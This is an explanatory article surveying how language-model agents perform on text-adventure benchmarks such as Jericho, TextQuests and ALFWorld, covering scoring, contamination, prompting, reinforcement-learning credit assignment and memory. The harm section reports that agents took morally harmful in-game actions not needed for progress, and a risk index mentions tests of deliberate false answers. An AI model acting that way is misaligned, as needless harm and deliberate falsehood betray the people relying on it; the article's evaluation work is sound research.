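A Jericho score of 24.9% is better than it looks, because even the walkthroughs earn only 58.2% of the points in 100 commands, by the latest count. They earn every point within that limit in just 20 of the 54 games, and they earn only 29% in Zork I and 11% in Anchorhead. In four games, the first 50 commands of the walkthrough earn no points.

GPT-6 Astra scored a little over 40% of what the walkthrough scores in the same number of commands. Cui and colleagues chose not to rescale the scores this way because the meaning of a rescaled score would depend on the number of commands allowed, and because the walkthrough isn't necessarily the fastest route to the points. Its score of 58.2% is therefore only a lower limit on what a perfect player could score.

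Cui and colleagues compared five strong models that reason at length before they answer with five that don't, with a limit of 100 commands per run. The reasoning models averaged 16.2% against 10.0%, and finished 3.6% of their games against 0.4%. The two groups ran out of commands in 96.4% and 99.2% of their runs, but most models had stopped making progress well before then, and extra turns would have prolonged their wandering. Seven of the games can be finished in 50 commands, and even the best models didn't finish those consistently.

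Cui and colleagues then gave seven models 300 commands each, in a single run. The largest gain on Jericho was 16.4 points. The models' gains were fairly predictable from their behaviour in the easier games. Those that kept repeating failed commands there gained the least from the extra turns.

The newest models do score higher when they have more commands. With 500 commands, GPT-6 Astra rose from 24.9% to 66.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 20.0% to 57.0%, averaged over five runs of each game. The walkthrough reaches 95.8% in 500 commands, and GPT-6 Astra stayed 29 to 33 points behind it from 100 to 500 commands.

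The model's missing points are concentrated in certain games. In 25 of the 54 games, at least one of its five runs collected every point. In the other 29 none did, although the walkthrough collects every point within 500 commands in 21 of them, and these games account for 76% of the model's gap to the walkthrough. Part of the 66.9% comes from knowing published solutions to famous games, so it is a poor estimate of how well the model would play a game it has never read about.

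### Counting two kinds of mistake

A score doesn't show why a model got stuck, so Cui and colleagues wrote software that replays each transcript and counts two kinds of error. The first is repetition, where the model repeats a rejected command word for word or gets into a loop of failing commands. Rephrasing a rejected command doesn't count, since that is a sensible way to deal with a parser. The second is acting on an object that isn't there. The software tracks where every object is, so it can detect when the model tries to use a lamp it left in another room, an object the game has removed, or one that never existed.

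The ten best configurations made between 4.4 and 9.5 such errors per game, and the median over all configurations was 32. Configurations that made fewer errors generally scored higher (rank correlation 0.87). One exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which made only 11.6 errors per game but scored 15.5% overall, so a model can make few of both kinds of mistake and still score poorly.

Cui and colleagues attribute the low Jericho scores in large part to a third kind of failure, poor strategy, but they don't count it automatically. A wasted command looks the same in a transcript as an exploratory one, and the difference depends on what the model already knew.

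On Jericho alone, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 errors in its first 100 commands and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 8.2. The ten best configurations in the main ranking made between 7.7 and 11.6. GPT-6 Astra therefore leads much more clearly in points than in avoiding these errors.

### When a model plays the game by itself

Several Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often failed to stop after writing one command, a problem unrelated to their skill at the games. They went on to write the game's reply, their next command and further replies, sometimes up to an invented ending, and on later turns they treated the invented events as real. Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of the 1,100 Claude Opus 4.8 responses they checked. The model's average score on matched games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%.

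The TALES software passes the model's whole reply to the game, so these replies reached the parser as several paragraphs of fiction. Cui and colleagues let the affected models submit each command through an action tool, a separate channel that accepts one action at a time. They chose this over writing code to cut out the first command because they wanted to avoid repairs for particular models. To check that the tool gave no advantage, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 with and without it, and its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 plays without the tool.

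The difference between 5% and 39% came entirely from how the model's text reached the game. A strong model's very low score on a text game is therefore suspect if the experimenter doesn't describe the software between the model and the game.

### TextQuests and its checkpoints

TALES relies on the points each game awards. Phan and colleagues, who built TextQuests at the Center for AI Safety, think these points are a poor measure of a player's progress. Infocom's designers often gave points to reward exploration or encourage people to play again. Players can finish the detective game The Witness, which has as many as 30 endings, or the mystery Moonmist without the maximum score.

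They therefore labelled checkpoints in each of the 25 games, such as essential puzzles and milestones on the way to the end. A model's progress in a game, $P_g$, is the largest percentage of checkpoints that it had completed at any point in the run. If it passes a quarter of them and then walks into a dead state, it keeps its 25%. The overall result is the average over the games:

$$\text{Average progress} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{g=1}^{25} P_g$$

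This measure captures what most people mean by getting through a game, but it depends on somebody's judgement of which steps are necessary. A model gets no credit for sensible discoveries off the main path.

The limit of 500 commands is enough for a player who knows the way. TALES includes 17 of the same 25 games, and in 16 of them the walkthrough collects every point within 500 commands. (The exception is Trinity, where it has 78%.)

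Infocom packaged its games with maps, letters and other printed objects called feelies, and some puzzles can't be solved without them. Phan and colleagues put the text of the feelies into the prompt in every run. In half of the runs they also add the InvisiClues, hint booklets that Infocom published separately.

The booklets list questions that a stuck player might ask, with increasingly explicit answers, rather than a walkthrough. For example, a player who looks up how to operate the control panel at the dam in Zork I reads first that the bolt can be turned, then that this takes a wrench, then that the panel has to be active first. The player still has to find the wrench and the right button. Sometimes the answer is that the attempt is hopeless. A player who looks up a locked gate in Wishbringer learns that the gravedigger has the only key and can't be found, and is directed out another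 way.

### What the hints are worth

The published results cover 22 models from 2025 and earlier. The following table gives a selection, with progress in per cent:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 5 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
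| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 3 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 3 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 0 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 1 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 0 | 14.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 0 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

(Phan and colleagues list GPT-5's result with hints as 70.0% in their summary and 71.2% in their full results.)

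None of the 22 models finished any game without hints, and GPT-5 finished five with hints. The command limit wasn't the main constraint, since 300 more commands raised GPT-5's score only from 37.8% to 41.2% without hints and by about four points with them.

The booklet more or less contains the solutions to the puzzles, but the player still has to carry them out. GPT-5's gain of about 32 points therefore roughly measures how much it lost by not working out what to do. Since the answers were in its prompt, the 30 points still missing must have other causes. Phan and colleagues saw models misremember where they had left an object and fail to retrace a path they had just climbed.

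The hints barely helped weak models. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained one point and Llama 4 Scout three. A model has to find the relevant hint in a long booklet, recognise that it applies to the present situation, and act on it. The gain therefore also depends on how well the model reads, which makes it risky to compare gains between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed o3 by almost eight points without hints but matched it with hints. Gemini may have been worse at solving puzzles and just as good at everything else, but o3 may also have already known more of the solutions and so had less to learn from the booklets.

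Reasoning at length helped. Over the 25 games without hints, o3 wrote about 10 million tokens and GPT-4.1 about 0.7 million, and o3 got eight points further. Phan and colleagues found that the benefit diminishes beyond a certain amount of reasoning. Many turns only involve walking to the next room, so thinking hard about them helps little.

### How much luck there is in a score

Phan and colleagues ran each model once with hints and once without. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post on a much smaller test, is one of the few sources that show how misleading a single run can be. Its author chose events near the start of seven games, such as getting out of bed in the office-worker game 9:05, and counted how many a model reached within a limited number of turns (40 for 9:05).

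Most of the models played each game once, but Gemini 2.5 Flash played each one six times. Its results ranged from 40% to 46% in Lost Pig, from 53% to 86% in 9:05, and from 0% to 71% in So Far. The spread between runs of this model was often as large as the difference between models. The author concluded that using So Far as a test was a mistake, and that games with a fairly linear opening work best.

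Averaging over many games removes much of this noise. If a typical game's score varies by 10 points from run to run, the mean over 25 games varies by about two ($10/\sqrt{25}$). TextQuests results may vary more or less than that, since the games and the measure are different. The 0.3 points between Grok 4 and o3 are too few to rank them, and the 3.9 points between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 could be mostly luck. The 22-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is too large for luck to explain most of it. Tests that use a single game, like Aiken's zork-bench, need many more runs to distinguish two models of similar strength.

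Entropic Thoughts also reports that hints helped the models surprisingly little, which seems to contradict TextQuests. The tests differ in many ways, including the hints, the length of play and the software around the model, so I would put more weight on the larger test.

### Harm

Phan and colleagues also measure how much harm the agent does in the game. They use annotations from Jiminy Cricket, a 2021 project in which Dan Hendrycks, who also worked on TextQuests, and others labelled actions in Infocom's games by their moral significance. The harm score for a game adds up the degree of harm of each harmful action the agent takes, even if there was a good reason for it, and the final score is the average over the 25 games. Because the score is a running total, it grows with the length of play. GPT-5 went from 17.2 at 500 commands to 26.2 at 800, about the same rate per command, while Gemini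 2.5 Pro went from 15.9 to 39.8, so it did more harm per command in the later stretch. Models that got further also tended to do more harm, with a correlation of about 0.5 over the 22 models without hints, but Grok 4 did over 60% more harm than o3 while making the same progress. Llama 4 Scout has the lowest score without hints, 7.4, but it made very little progress, so a low score may only mean that the agent never reached anyone it could hurt. Hints nearly doubled the 22 models' average progress, from 19% to 37%, while average harm rose only from 16.0 to 16.9, so most of the harm wasn't necessary for getting through the story.

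### TextQuests in 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the organisation's AI Dashboard in late 2025, which uses TextQuests in two indexes. Progress in the games is one of five tests in an index of text capabilities, which also covers coding, systems administration, and expert and abstract reasoning. The TextQuests harm score is one of six tests in a Risk Index, where lower is safer. The others include tests of jailbreaking, overconfidence and deliberate false answers. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro led the text index and came ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk average, 33.6. Because each index combines several tests, a model can lead the text index by writing better code, or look safe on the Risk Index despite causing harm in the games.

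The long Jericho runs of Cui and colleagues show much of the progress since 2025 more directly, because their 54 games include 17 from TextQuests. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.9% in these runs after 500 commands without hints. That is close to GPT-5's score on TextQuests with the hint booklets in its prompt, and far above the 37.8% GPT-5 scored without them. The comparison is rough because Jericho counts the games' own points while TextQuests counts checkpoints, Jericho includes some very short games, and only the TextQuests agents could go back to a saved turn. But GPT-6 Astra was also ahead on the one measure both models share, Jericho after 100 commands, with 24.9% to GPT-5's 17.2%.

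## How much of a score is skill, recall or outside help?

GPT-6 Astra collects two-thirds of the points in the Jericho games within 500 commands, but that score doesn't distinguish puzzles it worked out from puzzles whose solutions were in its training data (a problem called contamination). The examples in the prompt, the software around the model and earlier training on the same environment can also raise a score, sometimes by more than the difference between two models' scores.

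### Reading a walkthrough and following one

Walkthroughs, hint books and speedrun guides for Zork I have been on the internet for decades. In 2023, Tsai and colleagues found that ChatGPT could describe the game and offered a walkthrough when asked, yet it scored 10 points out of 350. Early in 2026, Gerrits found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models completed less than 10% of the game on average. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 points, and longer thinking made no measurable difference. Aiken, who built zork-bench in April 2026 to study this, wrote that a model trained on the whole internet ought to finish the game on its first try.

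Gerrits concedes that the models may have seen walkthroughs in training, but takes their low scores as a sign of little or no contamination. That inference is weak, because a model could have read a solution and still be unable to carry it out. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* comes close to testing this. It put the game's manual and a full guide to winning Zork I into every model's prompt, along with a map for models that could read images. This was partly to make it matter less which models had seen the solution in training.

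A person with the same materials got all 350 points in 360 actions. OpenAI's o3-pro got 222 points in 348 actions, and most of the other models did much worse. DeepSeek's chat model reached the troll without the sword, attacked it with the lantern, and quit the game after 32 actions. OpenAI's o1 killed the troll and wandered underground collecting treasures, but never brought any back to the house. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely until it had to climb the chimney, which it couldn't do because it was still carrying the leaflet from the mailbox. When the author added an instruction to drop the leaflet, the model reached 98 points in one of several further attempts.

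Affine Layer ran each model once, so these scores are rough. The page also gives inconsistent results for GPT-5.4 Pro. The model scored 15 points according to the table, but according to the text it played best and almost finished the game. That run can't be used as evidence until someone has checked the transcript.

The chimney shows why a known solution can help so little. A walkthrough works only if the game is in the state its writer expected. If the player carries one object too many, loses a fight or meets the thief, the remaining steps may no longer apply, and the player has to work out how to recover. Affine Layer found that most of the models couldn't do this. A walkthrough partly memorized in training should be even harder to use than one in the prompt.

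In one of Gerrits's transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 noted that Zork's maze "has a specific solution", then planned to drop objects as markers or try the directions systematically. Apparently it remembered that a solution exists but not what it is. By contrast, a model needs to recall only one word to solve the "echo" puzzle in the loud room. Such contamination would add points at particular puzzles without making a model good at the game.

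Whether the models played badly also depends on the comparison. Gerrits had no human players. Aiken invited people who were new to Zork to play it for an hour in the same software. They got no further than the models, and only Claude Sonnet did better than they did. In Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's small test, the typical newcomer scored about 40 points. So the models of early 2026 played roughly like beginners, which is a poor result only for a player who has read the solution.

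A low score doesn't rule out contamination, so it is more useful to test how a model's score changes when the solution changes. Aiken's harness makes this possible because it can alter the facts of Zork. The drop in score between the original and the altered game would estimate how much of the original score came from recall. It would probably be an underestimate, because a model might still recognise a familiar puzzle under new names. An unpublished game, such as derekjames's home-made dungeon, avoids this problem, but it has no contaminated version for comparison.

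Recall is less of a problem in generated games, because a model can't have memorised where the mug is in a TextWorld kitchen that didn't exist when it was trained. But ALFWorld's test games are a fixed, public set, and ReAct's prompts, which include worked examples of ALFWorld chores, are also public. A recent model may therefore know the commands and the one-object rule from its training data, which would help it most in the part of ALFWorld that older models found hardest.

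### What the examples in ReAct's prompt contributed

Many researchers took ReAct's gains on ALFWorld as evidence that the thoughts in its two worked examples helped the model plan. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, an extended version of *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested that claim by changing the examples and leaving the test games alone. PaLM, the model in the original experiment, was no longer available, so they used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the other two 60. The success rates, in per cent, were:

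| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct's own | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Without thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All the thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| A stock phrase in place of the thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Some failed commands included | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
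| One example from another type of chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another type of chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The stock phrase, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, contained nothing about the chore. It did as well as ReAct's thoughts for two of the four models. GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts. With only 60 games, a gap of ten points could be chance, but the gap in the last row is far larger than that. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly copying the pattern of an example that closely resembled the test, and did little reasoning of their own.

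A simpler cause of part of the collapse is that the examples lacked commands the model needed. In the published code for the experiment, a model that had to put an object somewhere was given two examples of examining an object under a lamp, and a model that had to heat something was given two examples of putting an object somewhere. ALFWorld accepts only exact commands, such as "heat potato 1 with microwave 1", and the second model's examples included none of that form. Bhambri and colleagues point out that the types of chore share up to 80% of their actions, but the missing actions can be ones the agent needs to finish.

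Two of their other tests don't have this weakness. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two there. The examples contained every command it needed, yet its success fell from 52% to 9%. They also gave it examples of heating an object and putting it somewhere, then asked it only to put an object somewhere, and its success fell from 18% to 0%. These results support the original conclusion for that model.

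The criticism that agents copy solutions from the examples in their prompts applies much less to the best current models, which finish every ALFWorld game in TALES without any examples. It still applies to older ReAct scores and to any test whose examples are of the same kind as its questions. A score from such a test partly measures how well the experimenter chose the examples.

### One model, several scores

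A model's score on a single benchmark can change greatly with the set-up. GPT-4o completed no ALFWorld games when Bhambri and colleagues tested it with ReAct's examples, or with any of the variations they tried. It completed 57% when Cui and colleagues gave it only their short prompt. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), it completed 48%, although the prompt listed every admissible command. That prompt showed only the last two commands and observations, so a model that had searched six drawers would have no record of the first four. The three tests used different selections of games, but that is unlikely to account for a range from 0% to 57%.

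Cui and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both use a minimal harness. Cui and colleagues object to benchmarks that explain a game's hidden rules to the agent, because discovering the rules is part of what they want to measure. Phan and colleagues argue that nobody can tell how much of a heavily assisted agent's result is due to the model. But the saved games in their own test are also a form of help, and adding them notably improved play.

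Scores also depend on what happens when the player dies. Gerrits ended a run at the first death. In Affine Layer's runs, the model could continue but lost 10 points per death. TextQuests lets the model undo the fatal command.

More help doesn't always raise a model's score. Aiken had models play Zork for 500 turns with no tools, with a map they drew as they went, or with the complete map from the start. The models all explored at about the same rate when they drew their own maps, but their rates differed widely with the complete map, which Aiken attributes to the amount of text the map adds to the input. The open model Kimi K2.5 explored equally well in all three setups. Most models found fewer than half of the rooms. Affine Layer's harness at first filtered the model's commands, which confused o3-pro so much that it kept repeating itself until the author removed the filter.

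Affine Layer argues that a model should get whatever help a person would get, and people who bought Zork had a manual and often a map. That rule is sensible for comparing models with people, but a harness that gives little help is better for comparing models with each other. A heavily assisted run, like GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win with the game's source code, can show that a model can finish a game with its tools, but not how it would have done without them. Cost also makes it hard to measure how much a harness helps. Affine Layer paid about $23 per 100 actions for o3-pro, and few people can afford to repeat such a run often enough to separate a tool's effect from luck.

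### How a model learns from a finished chore

The last way to raise a score is to train the model on the environment itself. Researchers mostly do this by reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, using the 1.5- or 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Sparse reward is again the main difficulty, since an attempt can run to 50 commands and more than 20,000 tokens before any reward. The training method then has to determine which of those commands contributed to it.

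Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe the two standard methods on which this work builds. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, as KG-A2C did, and the critic takes up a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

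$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. This works well for a mathematics problem with one answer, but in a 50-command chore it rewards the pointless commands of a successful attempt as much as the useful ones.

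Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, adds a second comparison between individual commands. Eight attempts at the same chore begin in the same room with the same text, and they often pass through the same situations later, especially when an inexperienced model goes around in circles. GiGPO searches the finished attempts for situations that occur more than once, which Feng and colleagues call anchor states, and compares the commands that the model chose there. Each command counts for the reward that eventually followed, discounted by 0.95 for every turn in between:

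$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} 0.95^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Suppose that a model makes three attempts to heat a potato and put it on the countertop, and that success is worth 10. In attempt A, it goes straight to the fridge and wins six commands later. In attempt B, it starts with a cabinet and wins 20 commands later. In attempt C, it starts with the garbage can and never finishes. The calculation below uses the version of GiGPO that subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation:

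| Attempt | First command | Reward | Credit for the whole attempt | Discounted reward | Credit for the first command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Go to fridge | 10 | +3.33 | 7.35 | +3.71 | +7.04 |
| B | Go to cabinet | 10 | +3.33 | 3.58 | −0.06 | +3.27 |
| C | Go to garbage can | 0 | −6.67 | 0 | −3.65 | −10.31 |

GRPO would give the first commands of A and B equal credit. GiGPO gives choosing the fridge more than twice the credit of choosing the cabinet, although both attempts succeeded. This requires no additional play, and the extra arithmetic takes about half a second of a six-minute training round. When Feng and colleagues removed either kind of credit, success fell.

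GiGPO depends on finding situations that match. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of situations recurred because the text is so uniform. Exact matches would probably be rarer in a game like Zork, where a thief wanders about and fights vary, and without any matches GiGPO becomes plain GRPO.

Two situations can also look identical when the agent has made different progress. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which the agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands, once before finding the object and once after moving it. A command from the second visit is more likely to end in success because most of the work is complete, so comparing commands from the two visits gives it credit that belongs to earlier commands. The paper's method, MCGPO, therefore compares commands only when the agent has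 also made the same progress, which it determines from hand-written rules about the task.

### What the success rates are worth

MCGPO builds on GraphGPO, the method of *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), which assigns credit with a graph of all the situations in a group of attempts. Zhang and colleagues compare these methods on ALFWorld. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
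|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| No training, ReAct prompt | 12.8 | 31.2 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| GraphGPO | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| MCGPO | 93.7 | 96.3 |

*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 90.1% and 96.1% for a method that uses a reverse-to-forward curriculum. Training clearly works, since it takes a model from completing one chore in 20 to more than nine in ten. The order of the best methods is much less certain, because MCGPO leads GraphGPO by only 1 to 1.5 points and results vary by about as much across the three training runs.

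The rows also come from different experiments. Feng and colleagues trained for 150 updates, and Zhang and colleagues for 250. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* reports that ALFWorld's default observations are incomplete, and adds to each one the agent's location and any objects it is holding. Its GRPO and GiGPO results come from new runs in this easier version, while those in the table come from Feng and colleagues. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its 1.5-billion-parameter model every five updates and compares the best result with figures from earlier papers. The maximum of more than 50 noisy tests will usually be higher than the model's true success rate. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the last five tests.

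ScienceWorld leaves more room for improvement than ALFWorld. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), two trained models reach 80% and 82% on ScienceWorld tasks of the kind they trained on and 75% and 78% on unseen ones. On ALFWorld they reach 96% to 98%, with no drop in unseen rooms, so they have learned more than where objects are in the training rooms. But an unseen ALFWorld room still has the same six types of chore, the same commands and the same sentence patterns, and in Feng and colleagues' set-up the prompt still lists what the agent can do. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o by almost 40 points in that test, but this is not evidence that it is the better agent elsewhere.

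*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in one environment and tested them in several. Most trained models did somewhat better than untrained ones, even where the commands and the necessary knowledge were different. But after a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, its score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25 because it no longer used WebShop's valid actions.

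*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found two properties of an environment that make training in it useful elsewhere: how much information the agent has to take in at each step, and how complex the planning is. Mixing small amounts of irrelevant text into the observations during training consistently improved the models' performance in other domains. ALFWorld seems to be weak preparation by both standards, because its sentences are short and uniform and its chores take only about six commands.

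## What do text games show about long-term memory?

A text game calls for two kinds of memory. During an episode, an agent has to remember where it left the lamp and which doors were locked. If it plays again, it should also remember what killed it last time. Researchers usually test the two separately. TextQuests and TALES score single episodes, so they measure only how well an agent uses the history of the current game. In other tests, the agent plays the same game dozens of times and researchers check whether its score rises. The agent can usually carry over only what the harness saves between episodes, such as transcripts, notes or a table of past commands.

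### Using a long history

In TextQuests, Phan and colleagues never remove anything from a model's input, so it grows with every turn. In the runs without hints, the longest inputs ranged from 78,000 tokens for GPT-4.1 mini to 140,000 for Claude Opus 4, which is still only about 280 per turn. When these models misremembered something, the correct information was still in their input.

Developers often test models on long inputs with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they plant one fact in a long document and ask the model for it. Text games are harder because the model has to notice, without being asked, that an old fact matters now. The history also contains statements that are no longer true. If an agent saw a lamp in the living room on turn 10, picked it up on turn 12 and dropped it in a cave on turn 200, its input includes all three locations, but only the cave is correct. And the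 model may have to infer a fact from several lines because no single line states it.

Phan and colleagues report that models playing Zork I remembered dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. After a successful "drop" command, the game prints only "Dropped.", without the location. To find the matchbook, a model has to locate that command in its history and then look back for the last room it entered before that. If it guesses a likely-sounding room instead, it may waste moves going to the wrong place.

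In Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to retrace their steps. A player who had gone north, up and west, for example, would have to go east, down and south. The model has to find the right part of its history, reverse the order of the moves and replace each direction with its opposite. Searching the transcript better wouldn't have been enough, because it contains only the way up. ChatGPT had the same trouble with reversed routes in 2023. Phan and colleagues report that all the leading models of 2025 also struggled with the maze in Zork I.

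A long history can also make play worse. As the history grew, the models became more likely to repeat actions from it instead of making new plans, and they sometimes acted as if they had picked up objects they had never taken.

Cui and colleagues saw similar lapses in ScienceWorld. For example, an agent failed to pick up an object because it worded the command wrongly, then left the room without trying again. Their harness also deleted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning after each command, which helps explain why its plans sometimes contradicted each other. If a model puts down a pot, planning to return with water, its next input includes the pot on the floor but not the plan. Late in a game, Claude also often relied on outdated facts.

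Reasoning lowered the model's score on ScienceWorld and slightly raised it on Zork I and on the much shorter ALFWorld games. No matching run kept the reasoning, so it's hard to tell how much of the loss came from deleting it. These cases also involve models from 2025. GPT-6 Astra makes only a handful of the errors that TALES counts in each game, so it would probably have less trouble with the matchbook.

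### Notes, summaries and graphs

Researchers had already tried giving agents a better-organised memory than a transcript. Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2024), in *AriGraph*, combined a knowledge graph with a store of past observations. Their agent, Ariadne, used GPT-4 and updated its memory on every turn:

1. GPT-4 reads the new observation and extracts facts as three-part statements, such as (key, is in, locker).
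2. It compares them with the statements already in the graph and replaces those that are out of date. When the agent picks up a broom, (kitchen, contains, broom) becomes (broom, is in, inventory).
3. The harness stores the full text of the observation and links it to the statements that came from it.
4. A search program finds the statements closest in meaning to the current situation, follows their links to related statements, and then looks for the observations that contain the most of them.

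The last search has to avoid favouring observations that are simply long or short. If an observation produced $N$ statements and the search found $n$ of them, its relevance is

$$\frac{n}{N}\log_2 N.$$

An observation with eight statements, four of them relevant, scores $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. One with two statements, both relevant, scores 1. An observation with only one statement scores 0, because its text would probably add nothing to the statement.

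Anokhin and colleagues tested Ariadne on TextWorld games that depend heavily on memory. In Treasure Hunt, each locker contains a key and a note about where to go next, and the hardest version has 36 rooms full of distracting objects. In Cleaning, the agent has to return 11 misplaced items to their proper rooms. The third game was a version of the cooking game. They then replaced the graph with other kinds of memory and kept the planner the same:

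| Memory | What the model sees | Input per turn, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every observation and command so far | 14,000 at turn 150 |
| Summary | A short account that it rewrites as it plays | 3,800 |
| Retrieval | The past observations most similar to the present situation | 4,000 |
| Simulacra | Observations ranked by age, importance and relevance, with reflections on them | 7,500 |
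| AriGraph | Statements from the graph and the observations linked to them | 6,000 |

Only Ariadne solved Treasure Hunt, in about 50 commands. It also finished the 36-room version, in which the other agents never found the second key. In Cleaning, the agent had to discard outdated facts about where objects were, so both the full history and Ariadne's stored observations were less useful. In the cooking game, the agent needed details such as the exact contents of the recipe, and the stored observations helped a lot.

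The full history was only 14,000 tokens, far below GPT-4's limit, so the agent that had it failed because it didn't use the text, not because it ran out of room. But AriGraph also helped Ariadne navigate. The graph supplied routes, so Ariadne could travel to any known room with one command, and it received a list of exits it hadn't tried. Some of its lead in Treasure Hunt must come from these tools. The reported scores are also averages of the best three runs out of five. Current models finish TextWorld's standard cooking games with only the transcript, so games of that size no longer require a graph.

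A second experiment, in NetHack, shows more clearly how much memory can make up for a limited view. An agent that saw only its current room scored 342 on average, and one that saw everything explored so far on that level scored 675. Ariadne, which saw only the current room but kept a graph, scored 593. Its memory therefore made up about three-quarters of the difference, though this figure is rough because each agent had only three runs and the results varied widely.

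### Learning from a failed attempt

TextQuests lets a model restore an earlier turn from a saved game, which gives it a simple way to learn from failure. Restoring resets the game but not the conversation, so the model can still read about the mistake it undid. After 500 commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were more than 10% ahead of runs without this feature, and the smaller Grok 3 mini was 6% ahead.

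*Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, carries lessons between separate episodes by having the agent write a comment on each failed attempt and putting it in the prompt for the next one. ALFWorld tells the agent only when it has finished a chore, so the agent needs some other sign that an attempt is going badly. The best version used a simple hand-written rule to detect imagined objects and inefficient planning, and it completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld games over 12 rounds of attempts. A game counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, so some of the rise over those rounds would have come from retrying alone. The agent still did significantly better than ReAct without reflections.

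More attempts don't always help. In Anokhin and colleagues' Cleaning game, a Reflexion agent improved a lot on its second attempt and got worse after that.

Majumder and colleagues' CLIN, also from 2023, keeps narrower notes about which actions caused which effects, for instance that turning on a stove heats the pot on top of it. Such notes suit ScienceWorld because they stay true in the next variation of a task, where the pot might be in a different room and a note of its old location would mislead the agent.

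### Storing, retrieving and choosing what to write

The newer tests use Jericho games, which leave much more to learn than a household chore. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, had agents play each of six games repeatedly from the same starting position, with 110 commands per episode. If $R(e)$ is the score in episode $e$ and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible score, the result over $K$ episodes is

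$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{K} R(e)}{K \cdot R_{\max}}.$$

This is the average share of the available points, and it rewards an agent that improves early. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player, the results were:

| What the agent keeps from earlier episodes | Average of six games | Detective | Zork I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Full transcripts, minus the oldest if they don't fit | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
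| Relevant passages retrieved from the transcripts | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| One running summary of all the transcripts | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Reflexion's comments | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| EvoTest | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The table comes close to separating storage, retrieval and knowing what to write down. Storing the transcripts raised the average by only 0.02. Retrieving the relevant parts of them added another 0.05. Replacing the transcripts with something a model had written about them brought much larger gains, up to 0.34 over plain storage in the case of EvoTest. So for Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of the shortfall that memory could repair was in working out the lesson of an episode. (The steps are not perfectly clean, since EvoTest also changes more than the notes.)

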